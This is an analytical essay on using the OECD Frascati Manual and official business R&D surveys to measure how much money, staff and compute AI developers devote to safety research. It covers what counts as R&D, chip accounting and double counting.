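# The Frascati Manual and Official Business Research Surveys as a Template for Measuring AI Safety Research

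## Official research statistics and the missing figure for AI safety

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also research how to keep those systems from causing harm. Nobody outside these companies knows how much money, staff or computing power they devote to this safety research, and there is no agreed figure or method for calculating one.

Governments have had official figures on research in general for about sixty years. National statistical offices send companies a questionnaire on their research and development (R&D), keep each company's answers confidential and publish the totals. Their definitions and counting rules come from the Frascati Manual, guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Some, perhaps most, of this system might also work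 for AI safety research, meaning research whose main aim is to understand, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

### Pledges, targets and outside counts

Most of the percentages in circulation are promises or demands. The economist Gan (2026) describes the best-known promise in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI with human intentions. Because the pledge was based on computing power secured to date, its share of the total falls as the developer acquires more. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips when it makes such a pledge, sets aside 20,000 for safety, and then doubles its fleet every year. Those 20,000 chips are 10 percent of the fleet after one year and 2.5 percent after three. The pledge also covered only one branch of safety research,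 and it does not show how much computing power was used.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors argued that developers should allocate at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use, a call that Gan also cites. Checking whether a company meets this target would require its total AI research budget and a rule for dividing it. The target also covers "ethical use", which includes work that many people would not call safety research.

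The forum writer ptd (2026) proposes a newer target in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The deadline is a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where, according to ptd's sources, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. A share of construction costs is an odd basis for setting a share of computing power.

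Outsiders can at least count publications. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model sorted them by title into safety, capabilities (work that makes models more able) and everything else, and Finke fitted a trend for each company. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Finke acknowledges that the method counts every item equally, though a blog post and a paper can represent very different amounts of work.

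Readers found bigger problems. One pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, and that none of the three companies publishes most of its research on making such models more capable. This second objection seems close to fatal, because if companies publish most of their safety work and keep most of the rest secret, safety's share of publications can change a lot while its share of research stays the same. The commenter who raised it thought a real answer would need non-public data.

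The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, draws partly on a questionnaire that asks companies for non-public data. Its July 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts assigns letter grades based on the evidence. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Of its 34 questions, 16 concern whistleblowing policies and nine concern safety practices, frameworks and teams. Technical safety research is one of the indicators, but the grades are judgements of conduct and do not show what share of a company's research goes to safety.

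### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026. No other developer appears to have published a comparable figure.

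Anthropic's figure is a real measurement, unlike the pledges, but it covers one week at one company and uses that company's own definition. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported Anthropic's caveats in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company calls the figure conservative because it leaves out work that serves both safety and capability, as well as the separate computing power that runs safety classifiers (models that screen for misuse). Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so a share of computing power understates the effort. Anthropic describes the exercise as a prototype and says other companies could not yet produce a comparable figure using a common method.

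One reason to measure computing power is that outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Salaries and budgets are closer to what most people mean by effort, but they are harder for outsiders to verify.

Even when only computing power is counted, the percentage for safety work depends on the total it is divided by. Gan's model of a developer assumes that 50 percent of computing power initially goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Safety research then gets 5 percent of all computing power, but about 9 percent of the computing power used for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives another invented example, with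 64 percent in capability research and 4 percent in other research. The 4 percent becomes about 6 percent when customers, idle chips and classifiers are excluded. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research, so it is not directly comparable with a target set as a share of all computing power.

A figure from OpenAI could also mislead. In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring uses. The figure matches the 2023 pledge by coincidence. Monitoring is a running cost, like guards at a factory, and it is doubtful that any of it counts as research.

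Dean and Larsen want developers to disclose such splits routinely. Each company would log its computing jobs, sort them into capability work and the rest, publish the split perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. They would class anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather class harmless work as capability work than miss some capability work. This is sensible for slowing AI progress, but a statistician who used such a rule to measure safety research would systematically undercount it.

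### How the Frascati Manual came about

Research statistics in the 1950s had a similar problem. Plenty of data existed on different kinds of research, but nobody had compiled it, and countries had no common rules for comparing it. Kuusisto and Flowers (2024), in *Evolution in the collection of data on work to create new knowledge*, draw on the economist Chris Freeman's account to trace the West's interest in measuring R&D to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957.

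In June 1963, the OECD met with national experts at a villa in Frascati, Italy, to settle those rules. The meeting produced the roughly 60-page *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development*, which soon became known as the Frascati Manual. New editions followed in 1970, 1976, 1981, 1994, 2002 and 2015. The seventh and latest, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), is about 400 pages long, and the OECD still presents it as the internationally recognised method.

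The Working Party of National Experts on Science and Technology Indicators (NESTI), a standing group of government statisticians and other national specialists, maintains the manual by consensus. Kuusisto and Flowers call it a negotiated document. Member countries had the draft of the second edition about two years before its adoption, and the gaps between editions have ranged from five to thirteen years. The manual brought the social sciences and humanities within its scope in 1976 but did not cover software in detail until 1994. Adding an official category for AI safety research through an eighth edition would therefore probably take a long time, but because the guidelines are voluntary, a single country could add a question to its own survey much sooner.

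The core definition has barely changed in that time. R&D is creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it, and five criteria help decide what qualifies. The OECD kept the wording close to earlier editions partly because many countries' laws, including those on tax relief, now refer to it. In 2008 the revised System of National Accounts, the international rulebook behind figures such as gross domestic product (GDP), adopted the Frascati definition and began to treat R&D spending as investment, much like spending on a machine. Statisticians therefore have a strong reason to leave the definition alone, so a measure of AI safety research would have to be a subdivision of R&D as currently defined.

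The manual is mainly a guide to measuring inputs, meaning money and people. The OECD focuses on these because the results of research can take a long time to appear and can turn up far from the organisation that did the work. Both reasons apply directly to counting safety papers. Inputs don't measure the quality of the research, but a company can look them up.

### From a questionnaire to an OECD table

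A hypothetical American AI developer spends $900 million in a year on research by its own staff and pays a university another $10 million to study how models deceive their users. It would report both amounts in the annual Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (the US BERD Survey), which the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics runs with the Census Bureau. It would enter the $900 million as intramural R&D, performed inside the company, and the $10 million as extramural R&D, which it pays others to perform.

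The office then checks the form for gaps and implausible answers. Where a company has left a question blank, the office may impute a value, or fill in an estimate. If the survey went to a sample of companies, the office scales the answers up to represent those it did not ask. It then adds up all the intramural figures to get business research expenditure, which statisticians abbreviate as BERD. The total includes the company's 900 million, but a reader of the table should not be able to identify that figure.

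Three more totals cover research by government bodies, universities and private nonprofits. The four totals add up to gross domestic expenditure on R&D, or GERD. GERD divided by GDP is the country's R&D intensity, a percentage that politicians often set targets for. The office validates its results and reports them to the OECD, which puts them in a table beside those of other countries, where the developer's 900 million is a small part of a single figure.

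The 10 million takes another path. It reaches GERD through the university's return, as research that a university performed and a business paid for.

### Counting research where it happens

If the developer and the university both counted the 10 million dollars, the country would seem to have done 20 million dollars' worth of research. So the system counts the money once, at the organisation that performs the work, and records its source.

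Avoiding double counting is only part of the reason for counting at the performer, because counting only at the funder would avoid it too. The performer also knows more about the spending. It has the payroll, and it knows whether its staff spent the money on research and in which year, whereas the funder knows what it paid. When a grant covers three years, or a contract mixes research with routine testing, the two can report the same money differently, and the manual devotes a section to reconciling their figures. Funder-based figures are still useful. For example, statisticians take government support for R&D from budgets, which show what a government intends to fund.

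Whether AI safety research is counted by performer or by funder could change which companies look good. A developer that employs few safety researchers but pays generously for outside work would have a low safety share by performer and a higher one by funder. The Future of Life Institute uses separate indicators for a company's technical safety research and its support of external research. Counting by performer is clearly right for a national total. But most people who ask about a safety share want to judge a company, and they would also want to know about the outside research it funds, which a performer count omits. A survey of developers would need to collect both figures separately.

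### What a template would have to supply

The official system has six parts that a survey of AI safety research would need in some form: a definition, counting rules, a breakdown by purpose, a means of collection, confidentiality and checks. These parts can be borrowed separately, and some look much easier to borrow than others.

The definition comes half finished. The manual settles what counts as research, but it has no category for AI safety.

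The first edition's method for counting research, which Kuusisto and Flowers reproduce, is still a useful guide. It starts with everything that specialised research organisations do, subtracts whatever is not research, and adds the research done elsewhere. An AI developer would start with the work of its safety teams, subtract tasks such as running monitors or drafting policies, and add the safety experiments done by the teams that train models. A headcount of the safety team omits the subtraction and the addition, so it could be too high or too low.

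Anthropic's figure is weakest in its breakdown by purpose, because it leaves out all work that serves two purposes. Collecting the data requires an organization that companies will answer. When the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers for voluntary replies, five responded.

Developers that keep their capability research secret might still report its cost to a statistical office that keeps their answers confidential. But confidentiality can also make totals difficult to publish, because a total for a handful of companies can come close to revealing what the largest one reported. The OECD describes R&D as a rare and highly skewed activity, with much of the total in few hands, and frontier AI must be an extreme case.

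Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be closer to an audit than to the checks a statistical office makes on a completed form, and it depends on the company's continued consent.

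## Which AI safety work counts as research and development

AI developers' safety work includes studying how models work internally, testing them for dangerous abilities, blocking harmful requests, moderating content and writing policies. A statistical office that followed the Frascati Manual would count only the work that produces new knowledge as R&D. The manual excludes work that only applies existing knowledge, however useful it is.

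Any safety share depends on where the line between R&D and other work falls. If one developer counts the staff who run its misuse filters and another leaves them out, their percentages are not comparable.

### The definition and the three types

The OECD's definition of R&D covers work meant to add to the stock of knowledge, including knowledge about people, culture and society. A study of why users trust a chatbot can therefore qualify as readily as a study of the chatbot's code. The definition does not require the work to succeed or to be useful.

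In the Frascati Manual, research and development covers three types of activity. Basic research seeks new knowledge about the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses knowledge from research and practical experience, and adds to it, to create or improve products or processes.

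A scientist who studies how neural networks store facts, with no use in mind, is doing basic research. One who looks for a way to train models not to deceive their users is doing applied research. A team that builds the resulting method into a particular product, and has to solve new technical problems to do so, is doing experimental development.

Much interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, falls between basic and applied research. The OECD calls this "oriented basic research", where researchers have no specific use in view but expect to build up knowledge that will help with recognised or expected problems. For borderline projects, the OECD suggests asking how soon someone could apply the results, and in how many fields. It recommends classifying whole projects, and accepts that the same team may do all three types of R&D.

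The manual's computing examples only partly help to classify AI safety work. One example of applied research is a study of what spammers do, how their business works and what motivates them, with the aim of reducing spam. A study of how criminals misuse chatbots would fit the same category. In the example of experimental development, a start-up takes researchers' code and develops a business case for a marketing product, but it is unclear what technical knowledge that would produce.

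### The five criteria in a company

To count as R&D, an activity must, at least in principle, meet five criteria: it must be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The OECD lets statisticians assume that most projects at universities and research institutes qualify, but wants them to check companies' projects against the criteria. The same interpretability study might therefore count automatically at a research institute but need checking at OpenAI.

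To meet the **novelty** test, a company's findings must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering don't count, even if the company learns a lot from them. A developer that adopts a rival's published method for making models refuse dangerous requests is not doing R&D, though an attempt to reproduce the rival's result could qualify if it finds discrepancies. Because of secrecy, an AI developer may not know what its rivals use and can judge novelty only by what it does know. Two companies that secretly invent the same safeguard would probably both report the work as R&D.

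The **creativity** criterion requires a project to aim at new concepts or ideas, which rules out routine changes. Developing a new method for a routine task can still qualify, so a new way to process data can be R&D even though processing data is not. Copyright is a poor test of creativity, since a programmer can hold copyright in code with no new technical idea.

The **uncertainty** criterion requires that, at the outset, nobody can say precisely what the project will achieve, what it will cost or how long it will take. The uncertainty must be scientific or technical, such as whether a new detector can catch disguised requests for weapons advice. Uncertainty about whether a stricter filter will drive away customers is commercial and doesn't qualify.

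A test doesn't count as research and development just because its result is unknown. The OECD excludes routine blood tests, even though the doctor who orders one doesn't know what it will show. It does count a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug. This distinction matters for safety evaluations.

R&D must be systematic, which means the company must plan and budget for the project and keep records of the process and the results. Small projects can qualify, even with a single employee, as long as a researcher takes part. An engineer who spends an afternoon trying to trick a model and writes nothing down has not done R&D in this sense, even if the attempts succeed.

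**Transferability.** Other researchers must be able to use or reproduce the results. Companies may keep their findings secret from outsiders if they record them for colleagues. Failed experiments count too. This is probably the most helpful of the five criteria for AI safety, because it would include the unpublished research, on both safety and capabilities, that Finke's count of papers and blog posts could not cover.

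### Where research stops

Product development is the whole path from an idea to a product on the market. Experimental development is one possible stage on that path, and it ends when the five criteria for R&D stop applying. The OECD gives the example of a carmaker that tests whether it can use certain technologies in a new model. Those tests are R&D because they might fail and engineers learn something new from them. Market research and setting up the production line are not R&D.

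R&D on a prototype ends once the company has made the necessary changes and finished testing. Building more copies after that is not R&D, even if research staff do it.

Large engineering projects are harder to divide into R&D and other work. After the test flights of a new fighter aircraft, the manufacturer may need up to ten more airframes to integrate it into an air defence system. Much of the work of combining subsystems for the first time counts as experimental development. The OECD classes a trial production batch and its operational trials as "pre-production development", which it excludes from R&D. It says that engineering judgement is needed to decide exactly where the cut-off falls.

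Routine tests do not count as R&D, even when research staff carry them out. Routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations is also excluded, as is data collection that is not an integral part of an R&D project. These rules would exclude much of what AI safety teams do in the weeks before a release.

If production or use of a product after its launch reveals a technical problem that takes new research to solve, the OECD counts that research as R&D and calls it "feedback" R&D. Suppose users discover a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Adding the offending phrases to a filter is trouble-shooting and does not count. If that cannot fix the problem and the company has to invent a new kind of defence, the work on it is feedback R&D.

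Companies test new drugs on volunteers in three phases before approval and sometimes in a fourth afterwards. The OECD allows statisticians to treat the first three phases as R&D "by convention", for the sake of international comparison. Phase 4 counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance. People could argue at length about how much of a phase 3 trial is research, since it is largely a check that a promising drug is safe and effective, but the convention allows statisticians to count it without settling that question.

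Official statistics can still cover companies' development work that does not count as R&D. The *Oslo Manual*, the OECD's guidelines for measuring innovation, lists R&D and software development as two of eight separate innovation activities.

### The guidance on software and machine learning

These rules mostly reflect R&D on chemicals, cars and aircraft. By 2025, software was one of the main reasons, perhaps the main one, that people asked the OECD to clarify the manual. That February, the OECD opened a consultation on a draft annex, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025). According to the draft, software accounted for nearly 43 percent of the R&D that US businesses performed in 2021, so even small disagreements about which software work is R&D can shift national totals.

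The OECD has since published the final version of *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* as a Technical Paper. The subtitle now describes it as "complementary guidance" to the 2015 manual, replacing the draft's "key issues and recommendations". The abstract now addresses its call for a review of measurement practices to national authorities, and still mentions recommendations on machine learning projects. The details below come from the consultation draft.

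The Frascati Manual counts a software project as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. For instance, the OECD counts creating original encryption or security techniques, but not using standard encryption or security checks. The US BERD Survey's instructions to companies, which the OECD reproduces, similarly exclude routine debugging, new functions for existing programs, and new software that uses known methods.

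Software that serves a larger research project does not have to be novel itself to count as R&D. It counts if the project is R&D, the project could not go ahead without it, and the company uses it only for R&D. An ordinary program that records a model's internal activity would therefore count when an interpretability project needs it. If the company also uses the program to fix faults in its commercial service, only part of the cost belongs to R&D.

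For machine learning, the OECD goes through six stages of a typical project.

In the planning stage of a machine learning project, R&D can include working out whether machine learning can solve a technical problem, identifying the technical uncertainties that stand in the way, and checking whether enough data exists to train the model. It cannot include dealing with legal constraints. The OECD adds that a company may need to do "genuine R&D" to anticipate an application's effects on society, which supports the case for counting research on AI's social risks.

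Collecting, labelling and cleaning data counts as R&D only when it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. If a developer pays contractors to label 100,000 conversations as harmful or harmless for an experiment on a new detection method, the cost is R&D. But if its content moderators also use the labels every day, the developer should leave out the share of the cost that serves moderation.

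**Model engineering** is the stage at which a company chooses a model's architecture, then trains and validates it. The OECD thinks this work is at best experimental development in most cases, even though practitioners often call it research. One reason is that most companies apply available models to their own data. The OECD makes an exception for a separate project devoted solely to studying a model's features, which comes close to describing interpretability research.

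The general presumption seems right for ordinary companies but less so for frontier developers. The draft's worked example, taken from Australian tax guidance, is a firm that combines satellite images and weather data to predict soil moisture for farmers. Companies that train the largest models face much greater technical uncertainties, which they can't resolve with existing solutions.

To evaluate whether the model is ready for use, the company runs it on test data, has experts look for errors, tests its robustness and checks that it complies with industrial, ethical and legal frameworks. The OECD likens this to phase 3 drug trials but does not extend the convention for drugs to AI. Whether an evaluation counts as research and development depends on whether the research part of the project needs it and on what kind of uncertainty it resolves.

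During deployment, the model starts to handle real inputs, and the company tests the hardware, the model's performance and users' reactions. The OECD compares this stage to phase 4 clinical trials. Most of this work will not count as R&D unless the company is still resolving a scientific or technical uncertainty.

The presumption against counting work as R&D is strongest for monitoring and maintenance, and it is dropped only if the company has to go through the whole cycle again. The OECD would assess the development of a new AI system for monitoring as a separate project, so building a monitor can count as R&D even when running it does not.

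### Ten safety activities

The table applies these OECD rules to ten things that AI developers do. The classifications are the author's own, not official rulings.

| Activity | Is it R&D? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | Yes, basic or applied research | It seeks new knowledge of how models work, and nobody knows in advance what it will find. |
| New alignment training method | Yes, applied research and later experimental development | It tests an original idea for making models behave as intended, and the idea may fail. |
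| New evaluation method | Yes, usually applied research | The OECD counts the investigation of new ways to measure temperature, and this is similar. |
| Standard evaluation rerun before release | Normally no | It is a routine test, unless the results feed back into research on the model. |
| Exploratory red teaming | Usually yes | It looks for unknown kinds of failure, but it needs a plan and a written record. |
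| Building a misuse classifier | Sometimes, as experimental development | It counts if it requires a technical advance, and not if staff apply known methods to new data. |
| Running the classifier in production | No | This is operation and maintenance. |
| Content moderation | No | Moderators apply existing rules to individual cases. |
| Writing a safety policy | No | It draws on existing knowledge, though research behind the policy can count separately. |
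| Social-science research on AI risk | Yes, basic or applied research | The definition includes knowledge of people and society. |

The interpretability study is easy to classify under the manual. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers a similar question in European law, namely which activities are "scientific" R&D under the EU's AI Act and which are product-oriented. Its tentative examples of scientific work include training models for interpretability research and creating "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a harmful trait so that researchers can study it. The Frascati Manual doesn't make this distinction, because it also counts experimental development for a product as R&D. A developer that reused its legal classification under the Act for a statistical survey could therefore leave out a lot of eligible work.

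Social-science research could go missing in a similar way, since the UK government's tax guidelines do not treat social science as science at all.

Red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, can be either research or routine testing. Trying 500 known attack prompts on each new model is routine testing, while investigating whether one AI agent can persuade another to ignore its instructions is research if the team plans the work and records its findings. A company that does both would misclassify some of its work if it counted all of its red teaming as research and development, or none of it.

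Work on classifiers can also be hard to categorize. Training one on new examples of a familiar type of fraud is ordinary software development, but finding a way to detect a harmful request that a user has split across several innocent-looking conversations could well be experimental development. A combined project can also count as R&D when its parts would not count separately. The OECD notes that combining several software projects can create technological uncertainty absent from each one, and the same could happen when a developer combines a classifier, a monitor and a specially trained model into one safeguard.

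### The dispute over evaluations before release

The standard evaluation is the most debatable entry in the table. Before releasing a model, a developer might use the same questions and scoring as for the previous model to test whether the new one can help someone make a biological weapon.

Pre-release safety evaluations of AI models can reasonably be counted as R&D because they resemble phase 3 drug trials, which drug companies can count. Both test whether a product is safe before its release, and both can stop the launch. Nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so evaluating it, like testing a new drug, involves studying something new.

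The blood test supports the opposite conclusion, because the test is routine even though each patient is new and the reading is unknown. The OECD also excludes prototypes that a company builds only to obtain technical or legal certification, and an evaluation that a safety policy requires before launch seems similar to certification.

On balance, it seems right to exclude a standard test of a finished model from R&D. The same test should count when it is run on a partly trained model whose developers will use the score to change the training, because it is then a necessary part of experimental development and does not have to be novel itself. Two identical tests with the same cost can therefore be classified differently depending on their purpose, which a log of computing jobs might not record.

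A convention like the one for drugs would solve the practical problem. Statisticians could agree to count all evaluations before release, or only newly designed ones. Counting them all would be easier, but a developer could then raise its safety share by running the same tests more often. Counting only new designs would prevent this but leave out some tests that do guide research. Either rule would be better than letting each company choose, and the narrower one is probably better for measuring research.

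### What the test leaves out, and what it leaves mixed together

Four of the activities in the table normally fall outside R&D, and two depend on the details. The table does not show what each activity costs, and developers do not publish that breakdown. But the activities that grow with the number of customers are among those excluded. A production classifier may have to screen every request, while an interpretability study costs the same regardless of how many users the model has. At a developer with a very large public service, running safeguards could easily cost more than researching them.

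The Frascati Manual would support Anthropic's decision to leave the operation of classifiers out of its 6 percent figure, but nothing in the manual's five criteria justifies leaving out work that serves both safety and capability.

R&D statistics normally exclude operations. For example, a carmaker's spending on airbags for the cars it sells is safety spending, but it isn't research. A figure for safety research is therefore misleading when people read it as a figure for safety effort. If a developer moves 50 engineers from inventing classifiers to running the ones it has, its safety research falls, even though its users may well be safer that year.

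A more basic limitation is that the five criteria do not separate safety research from capability research, because they concern the novelty, uncertainty and organisation of the work, not its purpose. New methods for training models to admit ignorance or to write better code both meet the criteria. Rerunning a standard test for dangerous abilities or a standard coding benchmark does not. Some projects have both aims, and dividing them between safety and capability requires further rules.

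The criteria also affect the safety share of R&D by determining total R&D, where the largest question is how much of a frontier training run to count. The manual's closest parallel is the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers, which companies may build almost entirely with existing technology and use for both research and ordinary service. The OECD therefore counts only the additional costs that result from their experimental nature as R&D. A large language model that a company trains mostly by known methods, studies intensively and then sells has a similar double role.

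Suppose a hypothetical developer spends $60 million on safety research, $340 million on other research and $600 million on a training run. If the whole run counts as R&D, the total is $1 billion and the safety share is 6 percent. If only $100 million of the run counts as experimental, the total is $500 million and the safety share is 12 percent, even though safety spending is the same. A survey that defined safety work carefully but let each company decide how much of a training run to count as R&D would therefore still produce figures that can't be compared across companies.

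### When AI agents do the research

Under the creativity criterion, the OECD states that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and that every project needs a researcher's contribution. This was probably uncontroversial in 2015. According to a 2026 IT之家 headline on Anthropic's measurements, the company's Claude model was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work.

Much of this work would still qualify, because the OECD's 2025 draft requires a company to have only one researcher for its work to count. For companies, the draft defines researchers as the managers, engineers, scientists, programmers and other professionals who formulate, plan or oversee R&D projects. Staff who carry out tasks under their guidance are classed separately, as technicians and equivalent staff. An AI agent that runs experiments following a scientist's plan is doing a technician's job, and the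 scientist satisfies the requirement, apparently even when directing a thousand agents.

A project is difficult to classify when an AI agent chooses the question, designs the experiment and interprets the results, while a person approves the budget and reads a summary. A company could argue that this person counts as a researcher, since oversight alone can qualify someone, but it is doubtful that reading a summary contributes much creativity. If no person is involved, the project does not count as R&D on a literal reading, however original its findings. Official R&D figures could then fall because AI was doing more of the research, even in a year when companies learned more than before.

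The OECD's own reasoning suggests a way to count research done by AI agents. The OECD infers the need for human input from the exclusion of routine changes, but this follows only if machines do nothing but routine work. An agent that proposes and tests a non-obvious hypothesis has done what the creativity criterion is meant to detect. The other four criteria do not depend on who does the work, and agents that log every step might meet the requirement for records better than people do.

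If statisticians dropped the creativity requirement altogether, companies could present any automated search as research. The OECD excludes the work of adjusting automatic welding equipment until it runs as fast and efficiently as possible. A program that tries thousands of settings overnight to make a finished model slightly cheaper to run does much the same kind of work. Statisticians need some test of creativity to exclude such work, but they could test whether the idea behind it is creative, regardless of whether a human had the idea.

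The OECD also raises the possibility that automation will make the stages of machine learning development routine, so that whole projects may no longer count as R&D. This is only partly convincing, because the results of a project can still be uncertain when its steps are automated. Geneticists, for example, still do research with the machines that made DNA sequencing routine. The concern applies better to some safety work. If agents run the same automated audit on every new model, the audit becomes a routine test, however sophisticated the agents are.

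Automation could also distort a safety share if it advances unevenly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how well AI systems perform tasks such as software engineering, running experiments, replicating research and generating ideas, partly because some tasks may matter more to safety research than to capability research. If agents took over capability research first and statisticians stopped counting projects without a human researcher, the safety share would rise even with no additional safety research. It would fall if agents took over safety research first.

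For now, a survey could count any project for which a named person sets the aims and is responsible for the results, and ask separately how much of the work AI agents did. This stays close to the manual's wording and would show how quickly the human share of the work was shrinking. Changing the requirement itself may take longer, because the OECD's working party had no plans in 2025 for a full revision of the manual.

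## Counting the money, the staff and the computing power

Once a developer knows which of its projects are R&D, it has to measure them in money, staff or computing power. These measures can produce very different safety shares for the same company in the same year.

### What enters the total

A company's intramural total, for research performed in-house, consists of current costs and capital expenditures, whoever paid for them.

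Current costs include labour. The OECD counts wages, bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes, but only for employees who contribute directly to research and only for the time they spend on it. Stock options are easy to forget and could be a large part of what an AI developer pays its researchers. Other current costs include materials, electricity, rented buildings and equipment, on-site consultants, and software that the company uses for a year or less. They also include research's share of overheads such as security, insurance and the central computer department.

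Capital expenditures are purchases of assets that the company will use for research for more than a year, such as land, buildings, machinery, software and patents. The company reports the full price in the year of purchase. It leaves out depreciation, the annual charge that spreads an asset's price over its useful life, because including it would count the same asset twice. Companies' internal research accounts often include depreciation, so the OECD recommends that surveys either collect it on a separate line or include clear instructions to exclude it.

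In the US BERD Survey, companies report their R&D expense, which includes depreciation, and give their capital spending separately. Both items are in the same section of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Form BRD-1*, and NCSES, the national centre that runs the survey with the bureau, lists capital spending apart from types of cost such as salaries. To convert the reported expense to a Frascati total, a statistician has to subtract the depreciation and add the capital spending.

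Capital spending is a small part of business R&D overall. In 2021 it was 8.3 percent of the total in the United States and about 7 percent in Sweden, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025). The OECD treats extraordinary capital spending year after year as a possible sign that a company has misreported its research. An AI developer that buys its own chips could therefore be flagged even if it reported its spending accurately.

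### Rented chips and owned chips

Renting equipment is a current cost, while buying it is capital spending. Suppose two AI developers use identical chips entirely for research, and each spends another $1 billion a year on other research costs. One rents its chips for $1 billion a year, including electricity. The other buys them for $3.2 billion, expects them to last four years and pays $200 million a year to run them.

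| Research total, in billions of dollars | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 4 | Four years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that rents, either method | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Developer that owns, Frascati method | 4.4 | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Developer that owns, expense with depreciation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Suppose that each developer spends $120 million a year on safety research, all of it on staff. The developer that rents has a safety share of 6 percent every year. Under the Frascati method, the developer that owns its chips has a share of 2.7 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the second, even though its research has not changed.

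Recording equipment purchases in full in the year they are made works for national totals, because thousands of companies buy equipment in different years and the peaks roughly cancel out. The peaks would not cancel out among a handful of AI developers, so expenses that include depreciation seem a better basis for an annual safety share.

The annual charge also has a weakness, because it depends on the lifespan the company chooses for its chips. If the company assumed its chips would last six years, the charge would fall from $800 million to about $533 million, and the safety share would rise from 6 to 6.9 percent. The OECD prefers to count purchases, partly because they are transactions that can be traced. A survey of AI developers could ask for both purchases and the annual charge, as the US BERD Survey does, and also ask how long each company expects its chips to last.

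### Chips that also serve customers

Most developers use chips to serve customers as well as to do research. The OECD gives computers as an example of assets that research shares with other activities. When no single use predominates, the company should divide the cost, for instance by the share of staff who use the asset for research, or by a calculation it has already made for its budgets.

Dividing chip spending between research and other uses by staff numbers makes little sense, since a few engineers can run a service for millions of customers. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, are a much better basis. If research took 60 percent of chip-hours in the year of purchase, the owner in the example would report $1.92 billion of its $3.2 billion as research capital. The owner would also need a rule for idle chips, because a research team may reserve many more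 than it uses.

A larger problem is that a chip's use changes over its life. A developer might train models on new chips and serve customers with them two years later. The OECD tells statisticians not to reduce past or current capital figures when a company sells or transfers a research asset, since this would create confusing revisions and even negative spending. The same would presumably apply to chips that move from training to customer service, so the research total would still include them at their original share. Depreciation avoids this because the company can split each year's charge according to how that year's chip-hours were used. If research used 20 percent of the chip-hours in the third year, $160 million of the $800 million charge would be assigned to research.

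Spending on rented computing also has to be divided between R&D and other uses. The OECD warns statisticians not to assume that payments to online platforms for software development, or the platforms' spending on their own infrastructure, are R&D. If a cloud company counted the chips it rents out as its own research capital, the national total would count them twice, once through the company's purchases and again through its customers' bills.

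New data centres could also inflate the total. The OECD notes that organisations may want to report the whole construction cost of a large, first-of-its-kind facility as research, but it accepts only the capital specifically identified for research use.

### Research that outsiders do for a developer

Developers also pay outsiders for safety work, and whether this is intramural depends mainly on who manages it. If a consultant works under the managers of a developer's interpretability team, the developer counts the fee as intramural spending, under other current costs. If the developer commissions a study that a firm plans and runs itself, the study is extramural research for the developer and intramural for the firm.

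A research project may need outside work that is not itself research. For example, a contractor might label conversations to a developer's specification, for use only in an experiment. The OECD would count the cost of comparable software work as part of the developer's intramural research, and the contractor should report no research.

Double counting becomes more likely when money passes through several organisations. Suppose a developer gives a safety nonprofit $12 million, and the nonprofit spends $8 million on its own research and passes $4 million to a university. If all three reported every dollar they handled, safety research would appear to total $28 million. The correct total is $12 million, because the nonprofit did $8 million of research and the university did $4 million. The OECD suggests that preventing this error may require explicit survey questions about money that organisations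 pass on.

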